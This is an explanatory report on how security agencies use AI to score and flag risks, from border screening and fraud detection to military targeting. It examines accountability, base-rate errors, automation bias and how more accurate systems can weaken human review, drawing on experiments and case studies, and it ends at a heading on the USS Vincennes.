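# Explainability, accountability and human control when AI assesses security risks

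## What is AI-enhanced risk management, and where is it used in security?

AI-enhanced risk management is the use of artificial intelligence to identify, score, rank or forecast threats that a security body then acts on. Border agencies use it to choose which travellers to search, banks to choose which payments to investigate, and armed forces to find possible targets in satellite images. The software produces a risk assessment, which can be a score, flag, ranking, forecast or recommendation about a person, object or event. A person usually still makes the formal decision, so the software is a decision-support system. The reviewer is the person who must accept, change or reject the assessment.

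Large agencies now do this routinely. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs the country's border, immigration and transport security agencies, listed 238 uses of AI in its inventory for 2025, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Of these, 86 were for law enforcement, and DHS classed 35 of those as "high-impact", meaning their output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on rights or safety.

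### The risk management cycle

Security bodies managed risk long before they had machine learning. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) describes the general process in *Risk management* (2018), which any organisation can apply. After setting its scope and criteria, the organisation identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and how harmful each risk is, and evaluates which risks deserve action. It then treats those risks and monitors the results. For a border agency, treatment might mean searching a car, and monitoring would include recording whether the search found anything.

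At the analysis step, national security practitioners often use a formula that appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026): risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat covers hostile actors, their intentions and their capabilities; vulnerability covers the weaknesses they could exploit; and consequence covers the harm that would follow. Because the terms are multiplied, a bad estimate of any one distorts the result.

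Agencies use AI mostly to identify and analyze risks, where software can search far more records than staff could read. AI also plays a less visible part in evaluation. Someone in the agency decides how high a score must be to trigger an alert, and the software then sorts the cases. People still handle most of the treatment of risks, but DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (2017) explains that in some places the department's software automatically puts cargo on hold when a shipment scores above a set level. During monitoring, agencies can use the results of searches to improve the next round of rules, but an agency that searches only flagged cases learns little about the threats its software missed.

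### One flagged traveller

The San Ysidro crossing between Mexico and California handles over 40,000 passenger vehicles a day. Drivers generally provide no information in advance, and an officer of US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), a DHS agency, has less than a minute to assess each car. Hysen (2023) told Congress in *How are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?* that a machine learning model took less than 1.4 seconds to find a potentially suspicious pattern in one car's crossing history and sent an alert. The officer considered the alert and referred the car to secondary inspection, where colleagues found over 75 kilograms of narcotics in the rear panels and petrol tank and arrested the driver and passenger. Hysen said the officer would have had no reason to inspect the car more closely than usual without the alert.

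CBP's main tool for such alerts, the Automated Targeting System, draws on border crossings, number plate registrations, visa files, arrest warrants, the terrorist watchlist and other sources. It compares these data with rules that CBP derives from officers' experience, past cases, trend analysis and raw intelligence. According to DHS in 2017, the system scores cargo and vehicles but checks travellers only for matches with the rules, and officers review each match. Critics writing for Just Security, an online law and policy forum, argue that agencies too often use such tools in discriminatory ways.

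Hysen, then the department's chief information officer, chose a successful case. He also reported that the models' referrals led to 240 seizures in 2023 up to mid-September, but not how many referrals turned up nothing. Tau and Burke (2025) give a contrasting example in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, an Associated Press investigation of a programme that uses number plate cameras and an algorithm to flag unusual journeys well inside the United States. In 2022 federal agents noticed that Alek Schott, of Houston, had made an overnight trip to a town near the border. He had been there for a business meeting with a colleague. At the Border Patrol's request, sheriff's deputies pulled him over, held him for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing.

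At San Ysidro, the officer who received the alert also decided what to do about it. In Schott's case, the deputy who stopped him was acting on a tip from agents elsewhere. The deputy later testified about their technology: "I just know that they have a lot of toys over there". Police call this kind of stop a "whisper stop". The official reason is a traffic offence, and the driver never learns the real one.

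### The main security uses

In border screening, AI lets an agency examine everyone before arrival and question only a few. CBP's vehicle models are already in use, and the European Union plans another system, the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), for visitors who don't need a visa. Its central unit, at the border agency Frontex, will define risk indicators for illegal immigration, security and epidemic disease. Software will compare each application with those indicators, and national officials must manually review every match, according to Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS* (2026). Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos* reports that the European Commission has since postponed the launch without setting a new date.

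Police use AI to match faces, sort tips and search for patterns in people's movements. The Border Patrol's plate-reader programme is as much a policing tool as a border one, since it leads local police to stop drivers whom nobody suspected beforehand. Evidence of its value is thin and contradictory. One former agent told Tau and Burke that he found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for, but an official from another sector knew of no successful seizure based on plate patterns alone.

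The law requires banks to report suspicious transactions. Their older software applies fixed rules, such as a limit on cash deposits. Machine learning can instead compare a payment with the customer's own history and with the behaviour of similar customers, and HSBC uses such a system, which it developed with Google. Financial data are also used in other security work. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP is surveilling and detaining drivers with suspicious driving patterns* records a September 2026 news report that Border Patrol teams had reviewed financial records for signs of smuggling and passed information to state and local police, who used it to stop at least one driver.

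Security teams receive more alerts than their analysts can read, and an intruder can move through a network in minutes. AI ranks the alerts and sometimes responds to them. Microsoft's Defender software, for instance, can automatically disconnect a compromised computer or disable a user account, and an analyst can reverse either action.

AI adds speed and coverage to military targeting. The US military's Maven Smart System applies image recognition to satellite and drone footage and displays the results on a shared map for the staff who propose and approve strikes. NATO bought a version in 2025.

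Strategic warning means alerting governments early to wars, coups and similar shocks. In *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) cite Raven Sentry, a US military system that forecast Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. They found no system in April 2025 that could reliably predict geopolitical crises, and saw more promise in using AI to track indicators of conflict and to lay out possible scenarios straight after a shock. AI models have improved greatly since then. But some of the difficulty doesn't come from the models. Wars and coups are rare, so there are few past cases to learn from, and they can depend on one leader's impulse.

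### Accountability

Accountability is an actor's duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. This definition follows Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. The actor might be a police force, and the forum a court or a parliament. People also use "accountable" as general praise for open and conscientious officials. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes that virtue from the mechanism of answering to a forum, which an agency can lack even when its staff are conscientious.

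Each part of the mechanism can fail separately. In 2026 members of the German party Die Linke put 24 questions to the government about its screening of air passengers. The government answered with detailed figures in *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), but it withheld the names of the participating airlines as classified and had no evaluation of what followed from 76,204 referrals that concerned wanted objects. So parliament had a forum and an explanation, but it had no results to judge for most of the referrals.

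Schott went to court, which has stronger powers. His lawsuit produced sworn testimony from the deputy, and his lawyers recovered part of a group chat with federal agents that the deputy had deleted. In other cases, former officials told Tau and Burke, the Border Patrol had proposed dropping charges against suspects to avoid revealing how it used its hidden cameras, which would mean that no judge examined the grounds for the stop.

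### Explanations and human roles

A forum can test a decision only if someone can state the grounds for it. Three overlapping terms describe this, and a draft by the US standards agency, NIST (2021), distinguishes them. Transparency concerns whether the available output is enough to check that a system complies with the rules. Explainability concerns whether people can easily understand how the model operates, and interpretability whether they can use its output to make a meaningful decision. Usage varies, and computer scientists often call a model interpretable when a person can follow its workings directly, as with a short list of rules. For security decisions, the most useful sense of explainability is the degree to which someone can give the grounds for an assessment in a form that its audience can understand and test.

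At San Ysidro, CBP offers some transparency by stating publicly that it uses crossing histories. An alert that mentions an odd crossing pattern may be interpretable enough for the officer to act on. A judge would need to know more, such as which crossings counted, what the model compared them with, and how often similar patterns turn out to be innocent.

The degree of human control also varies. With a human in the loop, nothing happens without a person's approval, as when an officer decides whether to search a car. With a human on the loop, the system acts and a person can intervene, as with the automatic hold on cargo. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody is in a position to intervene. One system can combine these arrangements. Hysen expected AI to check cargo scans first so that staff could concentrate on riskier shipments. A person would then review the scans the software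 flags, while many of the others would pass without human review.

Meaningful human control is control by people who understand a decision, can change it, and can bear responsibility for it. A person in the loop may still have no influence over the decision. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the term "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36, and note that it still has no universally accepted definition.

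### Errors and base rates

A false positive is a flag on a harmless case. How many of them a reviewer sees depends heavily on the base rate, the share of real threats among all the cases screened. If *p* is the base rate, *s* the share of real threats that the system flags, and *f* the share of harmless cases that it flags, then the proportion of flags that are correct is

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

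Suppose that 100 of a million travellers are smugglers, and that a system flags 90% of the smugglers and 1% of everyone else. It produces 90 correct flags and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. Even if a huge technical improvement cut the false positive rate to 0.1%, there would still be about eleven false flags for each correct one.

The German figures show this kind of narrowing. In 2025 the authorities processed data on about 176.9 million passengers, counting frequent flyers more than once, and automated comparison produced 247,042 cases. Officials checked all of them and passed on 100,406, or 41%. Police made 1,556 arrests as a result, roughly one for every 159 of the original cases. Arrests are an incomplete measure of success, because the referrals also led to thousands of checks and 458 refusals of entry. All but 4,615 of the cases came from comparison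 with existing databases, which is likely to produce fewer errors than using patterns to guess at unknown offenders.

Earlier EU-wide figures, quoted in a letter from the EU's data protection board (EDPB), show that screening flagged 0.59% of passengers in 2019 and that 0.11% were passed on to the authorities. The European Commission took this as proof that the screening was well targeted. The figures also mean that human checks removed about four in five flags.

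Reviewers can rely on an AI system too much or too little. Automation bias is following the system's advice when it is wrong, or missing a problem because the system raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is rejecting the advice when it is right, or trusting it less than equally good advice from a human. A long run of false positives could plausibly encourage algorithm aversion, and a long run of correct flags automation bias.

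### The case for these systems, and the problem they raise

The alternative to a risk score is a person's unaided judgment, which also has serious faults. Balakrishnan and colleagues describe intelligence analysts who are short of time, attached to existing ideas of how the world works, and sometimes unaware that a relevant source exists. They also say that human analysis is easy to explain and has a clear chain of accountability. Psychologists have compared expert judgment with statistical formulas since Paul Meehl's 1954 book on the subject, and the formulas have usually done as well or better. A border officer with under a minute per car has to rely largely on hunches, which may be prejudiced and leave little record. Software can keep records. The Automated Targeting System, for example, stores which rules contributed to each assessment, which could give an auditor better evidence than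 an officer's memory.

There are good reasons to use these tools, and agencies often cite human review as the safeguard that makes their use acceptable. *Open Source and Social Media Analysis*, an entry in DHS's 2025 inventory, describes a high-impact CBP tool that has been in operation since January 2025. It lists testing, impact assessment and independent review as still in progress, and its answer to the risk of mislabelled objects is that an officer reviews all results. In an earlier inventory, DHS rated some tools as having no impact on rights because a human checks the output. Just Security criticised this reasoning because people tend to defer to automated results.

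That argument relies on the reviewer being able to notice a bad assessment and stop it, which accuracy does not guarantee. A model can become better at spotting smugglers while human control over the decision gets worse, because the officer sees less of the evidence, has less time to consider it, or finds it harder to justify ignoring an alert.

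## How can a more accurate system make human checking weaker?

Suppose a reviewer handles 50 alerts a day from a system that gets one in ten wrong. She meets about five errors a day, so she expects them and knows roughly what they look like. Her agency then buys a better system that gets one in a hundred wrong, and she meets an error every other day. Nearly all her checks now confirm the system's assessment. She looks less closely and gets less practice at recognising a bad assessment, so she is more likely to miss an error when one occurs.

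Whether this makes the whole arrangement worse depends on how much her checking declines compared with how much the system improves. Researchers have good evidence that checking can decline, but they know much less about how much it declines outside the laboratory.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic version of the argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about the control of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, then leave a person to watch the automation and take over if it fails. Bainbridge argued that people are badly placed to do either.

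Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" cites laboratory studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, an officer who must tick a box before clearing a traveller could do so without paying attention.

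Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. Many operators in the early 1980s had once run their plants by hand, and some people worried that later generations would never acquire the skills those operators still relied on. Conditions also tend to be unusual when a system fails, so the operator needs more skill than normal despite having had little recent practice.

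Bainbridge's most serious objection is that if an organisation installed a computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, the operator has no better standard by which to reject its decisions. He can only judge whether they look acceptable, which she called "an impossible task". The officer at San Ysidro is in a similar position. He would not have noticed the odd crossing history himself, so he can't easily tell whether the pattern is meaningful, although he can still search the car.

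She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training their operators. A retrospective, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

Her argument doesn't fully apply to security work. A plant operator watches a process that runs by itself, while many security reviewers must decide each case, which keeps them more involved. The half-hour limit probably applies best to staff whose job is to notice what the system has missed.

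### What later experiments confirmed and corrected

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested the claim about attention. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions, steering and managing fuel while an automated routine watched for malfunctions. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at noticing malfunctions it had missed. But when monitoring was their only task, people did it very well whatever the routine's reliability.

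*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a review of 40 studies, found that automation bias can occur even when people are doing a single task. Specialists had believed it occurs only when people do several tasks at once. In the single-task cases, people typically had to diagnose something and the aid's answer was hard to verify. Deciding whether a travel pattern is suspicious fits that description. The evidence was patchy, though, and few studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group.

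The review also reported that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid whose accuracy was constantly high than with one whose accuracy varied. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of US army cadets, quote this result and infer that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. That may be true, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because the variation itself may have kept people alert. In the 1993 experiment, the constant-accuracy group included people whose aid was constantly poor.

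*Human-AI collaboration*, by Collins, discusses an experiment in which Dell'Acqua compared recruiters using better and worse AI. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and did not improve over time. Those with the worse AI were more alert and independent, and their skills improved.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this pattern among people labelling data, who also raised fewer false alarms as targets became rarer. Combining several people's judgments usually helped, but in one study individuals missed more than half of the targets when these made up 10% of the items, and adding more judgments did not reduce the misses. If most people overlook a target, a majority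 vote won't catch it, so a second reviewer does not always help. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies the prevalence effect to AI and argues that highly accurate output can take more effort to verify because its errors are rarer.

The errors that remain may also be harder to spot. Developers tend to fix the obvious mistakes first, and Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors now often look plausible. A reviewer who is just as careful as before could therefore catch a smaller share of them.

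### Loss of skill, and the reward for checking

Direct evidence of skill loss is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, found only one study of skill loss. It covered four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Researchers looked at 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors carried out without the AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after. Patients were not randomly assigned, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop, and three months is too short to show that the loss lasts.

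*The Institutional Window* (2026) models how much practice people would need to avoid such a loss. Let π be the AI's failure rate, φ the rate at which people learn from its failures, and γ the rate at which unused skill fades. The share of cases that people must work through themselves to keep their skill constant is

*h* = γ / (φπ + γ).

A lower failure rate makes *h* larger. With invented values in which φ is ten times γ, people must work half the cases themselves when the AI fails 10% of the time, and 71% when it fails 4% of the time. The paper's own estimate for radiology is more than nine cases in ten, which would cancel most of the time saved. This result assumes that people learn from checking only when the AI is wrong. The paper also includes a version in which checking a correct answer builds some skill. If it built as much skill as finding an error, the required share would no longer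 depend on the AI's accuracy, and with the same invented values it would be only 9%. The required share therefore depends heavily on whether reviewers form their own view before they see the system's answer, or just glance at it and agree.

A more accurate system can also reduce a reviewer's motivation to check carefully. Suppose careful checking takes effort she values at 50 cents a case and lets her catch 70% of the system's errors, while without it she would catch none. Her employer pays a bonus for each correct final decision. If the system errs in 10% of cases, her checking changes the outcome in 7% of them, so the bonus must exceed about $7 to justify the effort. If the system errs in only 1% of cases, her checking changes the outcome in 0.7% of them, and the bonus must exceed about $71.

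Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version. With a simple bonus of this kind, the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. More elaborate schemes may slow the growth, but no scheme that depends only on the accuracy of the final decisions can stop it. Border officers don't earn a bonus for each correct decision, but if praise and blame depend on results, an officer whose system is nearly always right has little to gain from checking it. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of earlier work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, adds that an organisation might rationally choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. It suggests that a system with predictable weaknesses would be a more attractive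 option, because people would know where to look.

Yin and colleagues propose planting some errors and rewarding people for catching them. The reward for effort then depends on how many errors the employer plants, and no longer on how many the AI makes. Bainbridge had warned against something similar, arguing that operators will stop trusting a computer if designers raise its failure rate artificially. She cited a study in which performance was worse with a computer aid, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the aid added to his work. The two positions are compatible if the planted errors are few and realistic, but the right number is an empirical question.

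It is sensible to check less in some cases. Some of the AI users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their effort to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. Others checked less without noticing at the time. One participant said that finding an AI had cited a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". Reviewers who rarely see an AI fail get few such reminders.

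### When accuracy still wins

Let *e* be the share of cases in which the system errs, and *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches. Then the share of cases in which an error gets through is

*e*(1 − *d*).

A more accurate system can let more errors through if it makes the reviewer complacent. In an invented example, an agency's old system errs in 10% of cases and the reviewer catches 70% of those errors, so errors get through in 3.0% of cases. The new system errs in only 4% of cases, but the complacent reviewer catches just 20% of those errors, so errors get through in 3.2% of cases.

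In the example, the new system does worse only because checking falls steeply. It lets fewer errors through than the old one as long as the share of errors that the reviewer misses grows by a smaller factor than the error rate shrinks. Here the error rate shrinks by a factor of 2.5, so the new system is better unless the share missed rises from 30% to 75% or more. If the new system's error rate were below 3%, it would be better than the old arrangement even with no checking.

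One study in Sánchez's review suggests how much human checking might weaken. Ten British breast-screening readers examined the same scans with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them, so the share they missed roughly doubled, from 29% to 61%. If switching to a more accurate AI system weakened checking by a similar amount, the new system would need to make fewer than half as many errors for fewer to get past the human checkers. This is only a rough guide, because the study was small and included an unusually high number of AI errors.

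Much larger trials show that greater accuracy can outweigh weaker human checking. In a Swedish trial with nearly 106,000 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, against 5.0 with the standard reading by two radiologists, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common in the AI group. Similarly, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors, although people overlooked errors when the software gave no alert and acted on alerts that were wrong.

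Human checking can also make results worse, and the formula leaves this out. A reviewer who wrongly overrules 2% of a system's correct assessments adds nearly two percentage points of error, which might be more than a good system makes alone. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4, an older AI model, scored a median of 76% on difficult diagnostic cases, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

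*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which a worker divides limited effort among projects according to how capable she thinks the AI is. If she judges its ability correctly, a better AI always improves the joint result. If she underestimates it, the result still improves, but more slowly. If she overestimates it, she withdraws too much effort, and over some range a better AI makes the result worse.

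The formula gives a rate, but the number of errors also depends on how many people are assessed. An agency that finds a system cheap and accurate may use it on many more people. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, a review agency halves its error rate while applications triple, so harmful approvals rise by half. The formula also counts all errors equally, although failing to stop a bomber is far worse than searching an innocent traveller.

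However, better results don't restore human control. If a reviewer approves every assessment from a system that errs in 1% of cases, far fewer errors get through than under the old arrangement, but her signature doesn't show that anyone examined the case.

### Rare threats and false alarms

False flags far outnumbered correct ones in the earlier smuggling example, and attackers are much rarer than smugglers. If ten in a million travellers are threats, a system that catches 90% of threats and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else will flag nine threats and about 1,000 innocent people.

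Now suppose engineers cut the rate of wrong flags tenfold, to 0.01%. The system flags the same nine threats and about 100 innocent people, so roughly 11 of every 12 people flagged are still innocent. The system could wrongly flag only nine people in a million for half its flags to be correct.

The agency could truthfully describe the first system as "99.9% accurate", since it classifies about 999,000 of the million travellers correctly. A reviewer could easily take this to mean that a flagged person is 99.9% likely to be dangerous, when the true figure is about 0.9%. The 99.9% covers all travellers, nearly all of whom are harmless people the system correctly doesn't flag. A system that never flagged anyone would be even more accurate, at 99.999%.

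The flag is still informative. It raises the chance that a traveller is a threat from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 112, and it reduces the number of people to examine from a million to about a thousand. That can justify a few questions or a bag check, but it is a poor basis for an arrest.

With these numbers, complacency can also mean clearing people too readily. The system is wrong about nearly all the travellers it flags, so the reviewer will get used to clearing them and may clear one of the nine real threats. The system is right about nearly all the unflagged travellers, but one threat remains among those roughly 999,000 people. Human review of flags can't catch that threat, because the case never reaches a reviewer. If officers searched 10,000 of the unflagged travellers at random, they would have about a 1% chance of finding it.

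Individual users may not notice that a system performs badly, even when the events it warns of are fairly common. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. Sánchez reports that a later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw one patient at a time and couldn't judge the overall pattern. Judging by the study's figures, about one stay in fifteen involved sepsis, so it was thousands of times more common than the threats in the example above.

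### Why rare events are hard to test

An agency can use millions of ordinary journeys to measure how often a system wrongly flags innocent people, but it needs data on real attackers to measure how often the system catches them. If a system has caught nine of ten attackers, the best estimate of its catch rate is 90%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. The system would have to face about 300 real threats and miss none to show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 99%. At a rate of ten threats per million travellers, that means screening about 30 million people and finding a way to establish whether each one was a threat.

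Security agencies rarely learn whether an assessment was right. In breast screening, a missed cancer usually shows itself later, so the Swedish researchers could count the cancers that surfaced between screenings. A missed attacker may change his mind, or travel without incident and act years later. Agencies can use staged tests and old cases instead, which are useful but only measure performance against threats the testers thought of. Attackers can also change their behaviour once they learn what the system looks for.

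In Qi and Wang's model, better AI reliably helps people who judge its ability correctly. That condition is hard to meet when threats are rare, because neither the reviewer nor the agency has much data for judging the system. A long period without an attack looks the same whether the system is catching attackers, missing them, or facing none.

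## Do people catch the system's mistakes in security tasks?

Much of the evidence on how people check AI comes from medicine, but researchers have also run experiments on security tasks, nearly all of them military. Participants deferred to AI less than many critics expected. Soldiers and cadets often kept to their own view, sometimes even when the AI was right. In the best-known field data, however, Spanish police left a computer's risk score unchanged in 95% of cases.

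Both findings matter to an argument about military AI. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that legal and ethical scholars often assume, with little evidence from war, that people will rubber-stamp the targets an AI recommends. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, point out that optimists about military AI share part of this assumption, because good advice can't prevent mistakes unless soldiers pay attention to it.

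### Identifying aircraft

In the largest experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. Participants judged by features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft whose features were partly hidden.

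In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly chose whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, how often they switched depended on how much they knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined factual knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. They estimated that people with the lowest scores switched 20% of the time, people with a modest background 25%, and people with the highest scores 16%. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

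The top of that curve is based on few people, because only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly. Participants who switched their answers were also not necessarily making a mistake, because the advice was right about half the time. In the practice rounds, the average participant got 2.65 answers out of five right, barely better than guessing. At that accuracy, a participant has almost the same chance of being right whether they follow the advice or ignore it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who defers to AI than about who catches its mistakes.

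When an algorithm advised people who had done badly in practice, those with the least AI background were about as likely to switch to a wrong answer as to a right one. Among those with the most AI background, nearly 70% of the switches were to the right answer.

Other factors had modest effects. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the switching rate by less than two percentage points, and harder rounds raised it by between three and four points. People who got every practice round right switched their answers on the AI's advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every practice round wrong.

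Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To look for automation bias, they used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft. Civilians followed wrong advice in 9.0% of these rounds and cadets in 3.9%. Civilians failed to follow correct advice in 45.1% and cadets in 44.4%.

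These percentages are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and could not have led anyone into error. Using a statistical model restricted to rounds with wrong advice, the paper estimates that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and comparable civilians 18.2%. Both rates are about twice as high as the shares for all the easier rounds with advice.

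The figures for rejecting correct advice are less informative. The advice was correct in about half the rounds, so 44% or 45% of all rounds means that people kept their answer in around nine in ten of the rounds with correct advice. In many of those rounds, their answer must already have been correct. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer, so it doesn't establish their conclusion that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups.

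The difference between cadets and civilians is better supported, but its cause is unclear. The cadets started out much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the civilians' 52%. They were also mostly men, all attended one American academy, and took the survey in 2025, three years after the civilians. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and AI background. However, AI background had no significant effect in that model, so the result gives little support to the idea that teaching people about AI protects them. Selection, general military training or skill at recognising aircraft could also explain the difference.

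The cadets paid more attention than the civilians to how well tested the adviser supposedly was. They switched nearly twice as often for an adviser with extensive testing as for one still in testing, and it made little difference whether that adviser was an AI or a human. This habit is sensible in real life, though it means trusting whoever vouches for the system's reliability. It didn't help the cadets in the experiment, because the researchers had made the "extensively tested" adviser no more accurate than the other.

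### Approving strikes

Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross studied people closer to real targeting decisions. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), they built a replica of an AI system that the military uses to select targets and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants received intelligence from either the AI system or human officers, then decided whether to approve strikes.

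Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from humans than when it came from AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. This difference disappeared when they received more detailed information about the grounds for the recommendation. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

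It is strong evidence against the claim that soldiers automatically trust a computer more than a colleague. But it compares trust in two sources, and an officer could trust both too much. If officers approved 90% of strikes based on human intelligence and 80% of those based on AI, and only half the targets in each group were lawful, they would show algorithm aversion on this measure while approving many unlawful strikes. The extra detail also made people more willing to act on the AI's intelligence, which would be an improvement only if that intelligence deserved more trust.

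Schneier (2026) drew attention to the study in *AI for Military Support*, a post on his security blog, and a reader replied with an awkward passage from the paper. The passage cites reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that identified more than 37,000 suspected militants as targets in the early weeks of the war in Gaza. According to those reports, many operators came to trust the system so much that they approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. The reader wondered whether the participants in the experiment had behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching.

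The presence of researchers may explain the difference in behavior, but so may the working conditions. A participant in an experiment considers a few strikes with nobody waiting for the answer. An operator in a war may face a long queue of targets, commanders who want results, and a unit that has already decided how much checking is enough. The reports about Lavender are not a controlled measurement, so they can't show how many of the operators' approvals were wrong, but they describe conditions that the experiment did not reproduce.

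### Deciding whether to shoot

In an Australian experiment reported in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues asked trainee officers to act as the gunner of a remote weapon protecting teammates on a reconnaissance mission. The trainees could see the scene for themselves in 12 short video clips. In each clip, a stranger appeared who might be carrying a weapon or something harmless, such as a camera or phone, and the trainee used a mouse to shoot or let the clip run.

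A third of the clips had correct text labels like those produced by object-recognition software, a third had wrong labels and a third had none. The labels made no difference in the first round, which had 54 participants. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need them, so they darkened and blurred it for a second round with 27 new participants.

The labels had no statistically significant effect in either round. When the footage was clear, trainees decided correctly 78.6% of the time with correct labels, 78.2% with no labels and 75.9% with wrong labels. When it was blurred, they did slightly better with wrong labels than with correct ones, probably by chance.

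This is only partly reassuring, because although wrong labels didn't mislead the trainees, correct labels didn't prevent their mistakes either. Some clips showed a stranger carrying a camera with an unusual shape. When the footage was clear and he wore military clothing, the researchers' model estimates a 94% chance of a correct decision if he carried a rifle, but only 32% if he carried the camera. With blurred footage, the chance for the camera was 20%. In these conditions, the trainees would usually have shot a person holding a camera. Correct labels could have improved these decisions a lot. They may have helped a little, since the model estimates one average effect of labels for both objects and so can't rule out a small benefit in the camera clips.

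Participants were very confident in their decisions, including the wrong ones, and more confident with blurred footage than with clear footage. Many said they stopped trusting the labels once they noticed the first mistake. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues see this as a sign that trust in AI is fragile. Losing trust was also reasonable, because half the labels were wrong. The researchers suggest that future experiments use a system that is right 80% of the time.

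The second round was too small to show that labels have no effect. In one set of blurred clips, for example, the model's estimate of the chance of a correct decision fell from 87% with a wrong label to 70% with no label. That would be a large effect, but with only 27 people the researchers couldn't distinguish it from chance. The clips were also simple and lasted about 20 seconds, and some participants found them too slow to create any urgency. Trainees with less time or a more confusing scene might have relied on the labels more. Participants reported more often that the labels had affected their decisions when the footage was blurred, although the effect didn't appear in the decisions themselves.

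Dobos and colleagues argue that people may also follow a machine's advice partly to spare themselves guilt if the result is terrible, because they can then share the blame with the system. An experiment with video clips can hardly test this motive, because participants have little to feel guilty about.

### The USS Vincennes

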